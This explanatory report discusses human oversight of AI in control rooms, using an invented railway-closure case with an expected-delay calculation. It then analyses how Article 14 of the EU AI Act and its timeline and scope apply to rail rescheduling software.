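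An interface that adapts to the situation can become hard to predict. In the master's thesis *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) examines oil and gas control-room screens that generative AI could rearrange to suit the situation. These screens could show operators much less irrelevant data, but operators might no longer know where to look or notice what the software had left out. After interviewing eight operators and reviewing the literature, Öberg favours limited, predictable changes and a stable layout.

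Öberg's conclusion fits what is known about recognition, because an expert who recognizes a fault by the pattern of its readings would lose that pattern if the readings moved. However, eight interviews and a workshop with six designers cannot show which kind of screen leads to fewer mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let tasks shift between people and machines while keeping the screen layout fixed.

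The hardest conflict is over whether the user or the automation should have final control. Jalaeian and colleagues hold that users must always be able to take full control, citing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But the proof that a simulated car would never hit the one ahead depended on automation that could overrule the driver. Some protective actions must also happen faster than any person can react. Designers would do better to list the few automated actions that nobody can override and make sure every user knows them.

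### A railway line closes

Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of the Swiss and German railways, report that rail controllers currently watch traffic round the clock. When something goes wrong, controllers change a train's speed, route or platform, often within minutes. On a busy network, each change can delay other trains far away. The railways are exploring two ways of using AI. In one, software reschedules trains by itself while a supervisor adjusts its priorities. In the other, the controller and the software both propose solutions and check each other's. The paper reports no trial results for either, so the following case is invented.

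At 16:40 the overhead wires come down on a main line, closing a stretch that six trains are heading for. The trains can divert onto a slower route at a junction before the closed stretch. The AI rescheduler estimates that each train will lose 40 minutes if it waits for the line to reopen and 60 if it diverts. It recommends waiting, and plans to run the trains past the junction and hold them close to the blockage so that they can restart quickly.

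In a system built without the principles, the controller sees this recommendation, a predicted total delay of 240 minutes, and buttons to accept or reject. The arithmetic is correct, and the controller accepts. But the software based its estimate on past closures, most of them caused by minor faults, and has no information about the damage. A falling tree has torn down a long section of wire. Each train is delayed by 120 minutes, for a total of 720, and the trains have passed the junction before anyone knows this.

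In a system built on these principles, the display also shows that the estimate is based on a minor repair, that the repair crew should report by 17:00, and that damage to more than one section of wire would make the estimate wrong. It also warns that few of the past closures involved fallen wires. The controller, who has practised on recorded closures, takes the warning seriously and reruns the plan with a two-hour repair. Waiting would then delay the six trains by a total of 720 minutes. Sending all six by the slower route would reduce the total to 360 minutes, but the display of limits shows that this route has room for only four. If the other two wait, the total delay is 480 minutes.

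The controller does not know how long the repair will take, and the first train is due to leave the last station before the junction at 16:55. Mussi and colleagues describe an idea from power grids called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes. Changing the route takes five minutes, so the controller has to decide by 16:50, before the repair crew reports. Holding the train at the station for ten minutes moves the last time to decide to 17:00. The hold adds no delay if the repair is short, because the train would have had to wait anyway, but if the repair is long, the train takes the slower route ten minutes late.

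Let p be the chance of a long repair. The expected delay to the first train, in minutes, is:

- Run past the junction and wait: 40 + 80p
- Take the slower route at once: 60
- Hold for the crew's report, then decide: 40(1 − p) + 70p = 40 + 30p

Holding the train is better than running it past the junction if there is any chance of a long repair, and better than sending it by the slower route if that chance is below two-thirds. If the controller may hold a train without asking a manager, holding allows time for more information with little delay and leaves both routes open.

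At 17:00 the crew reports a long repair. The controller takes over the six trains, and their labels on the screen change to the controller's name. The rescheduler continues to manage the rest of the region. The first train is delayed 70 minutes and the next three are delayed 60 minutes each. The last two wait 120 minutes each, at stations where passengers can get off. The total delay is 490 minutes instead of 720.

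Many experienced controllers would have telephoned the crew whatever the screen looked like, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the principles. It also leaves out the closures in which the software's first estimate is right. If one closure in ten is long, the saving of 230 minutes averages 23 minutes of train delay per closure, and the controller has more to read and decide every time. That is probably worthwhile on a quiet afternoon, but less clearly so when three lines close at once.

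### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also sets rules for people who supervise AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision on human oversight, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

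- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in preparation.

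Even then, Article 14 may not cover the railway rescheduler. The European Commission's summary of critical infrastructure in Annex III lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not railways. Rail products come under Section B of Annex I, and *Article 2* exempts products in that section from most of the Act, including Article 14. Instead, under *Article 106*, EU lawmakers must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write future rail rules on AI safety components.

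A rescheduler might not count as a safety component either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that making a service more efficient is not a safety function, but a component still qualifies if its failure could endanger people. For example, software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently would qualify if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. Signalling normally keeps trains apart whatever the timetable, so most rescheduling errors only cause delay. But a bad plan could leave a crowded train stuck in a tunnel on a hot day, which a regulator might reasonably consider dangerous. A similar assistant for an electricity grid might have to comply from December 2027 if it counted as a safety component.

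Article 14 overlaps with the seven principles mainly on early warning and on the right to take a task back. It does not mention "what if" runs, reversible tests or the limits of the work. The stop button is a crude way to move tasks between people and machines, because a controller who switched off the rescheduler during the closure would suddenly have to manage every train in the region. Article 14 also does not require practice, although Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

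The rule about over-reliance is the least convincing, because awareness is a weak protection. Knowing what the diversion software left out did not protect most of the pilots who received recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance.

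Inspectors will also have to decide what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when someone understands a system's limitations well enough. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

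Grading tests is not safety-critical, but an overseer in a control room could likewise have full power to overrule the machine and no time to judge when to use it. To find this problem, inspectors could plant wrong recommendations in a simulator and count how many the overseers catch in time to act, since a checklist of screens and buttons would not reveal it.
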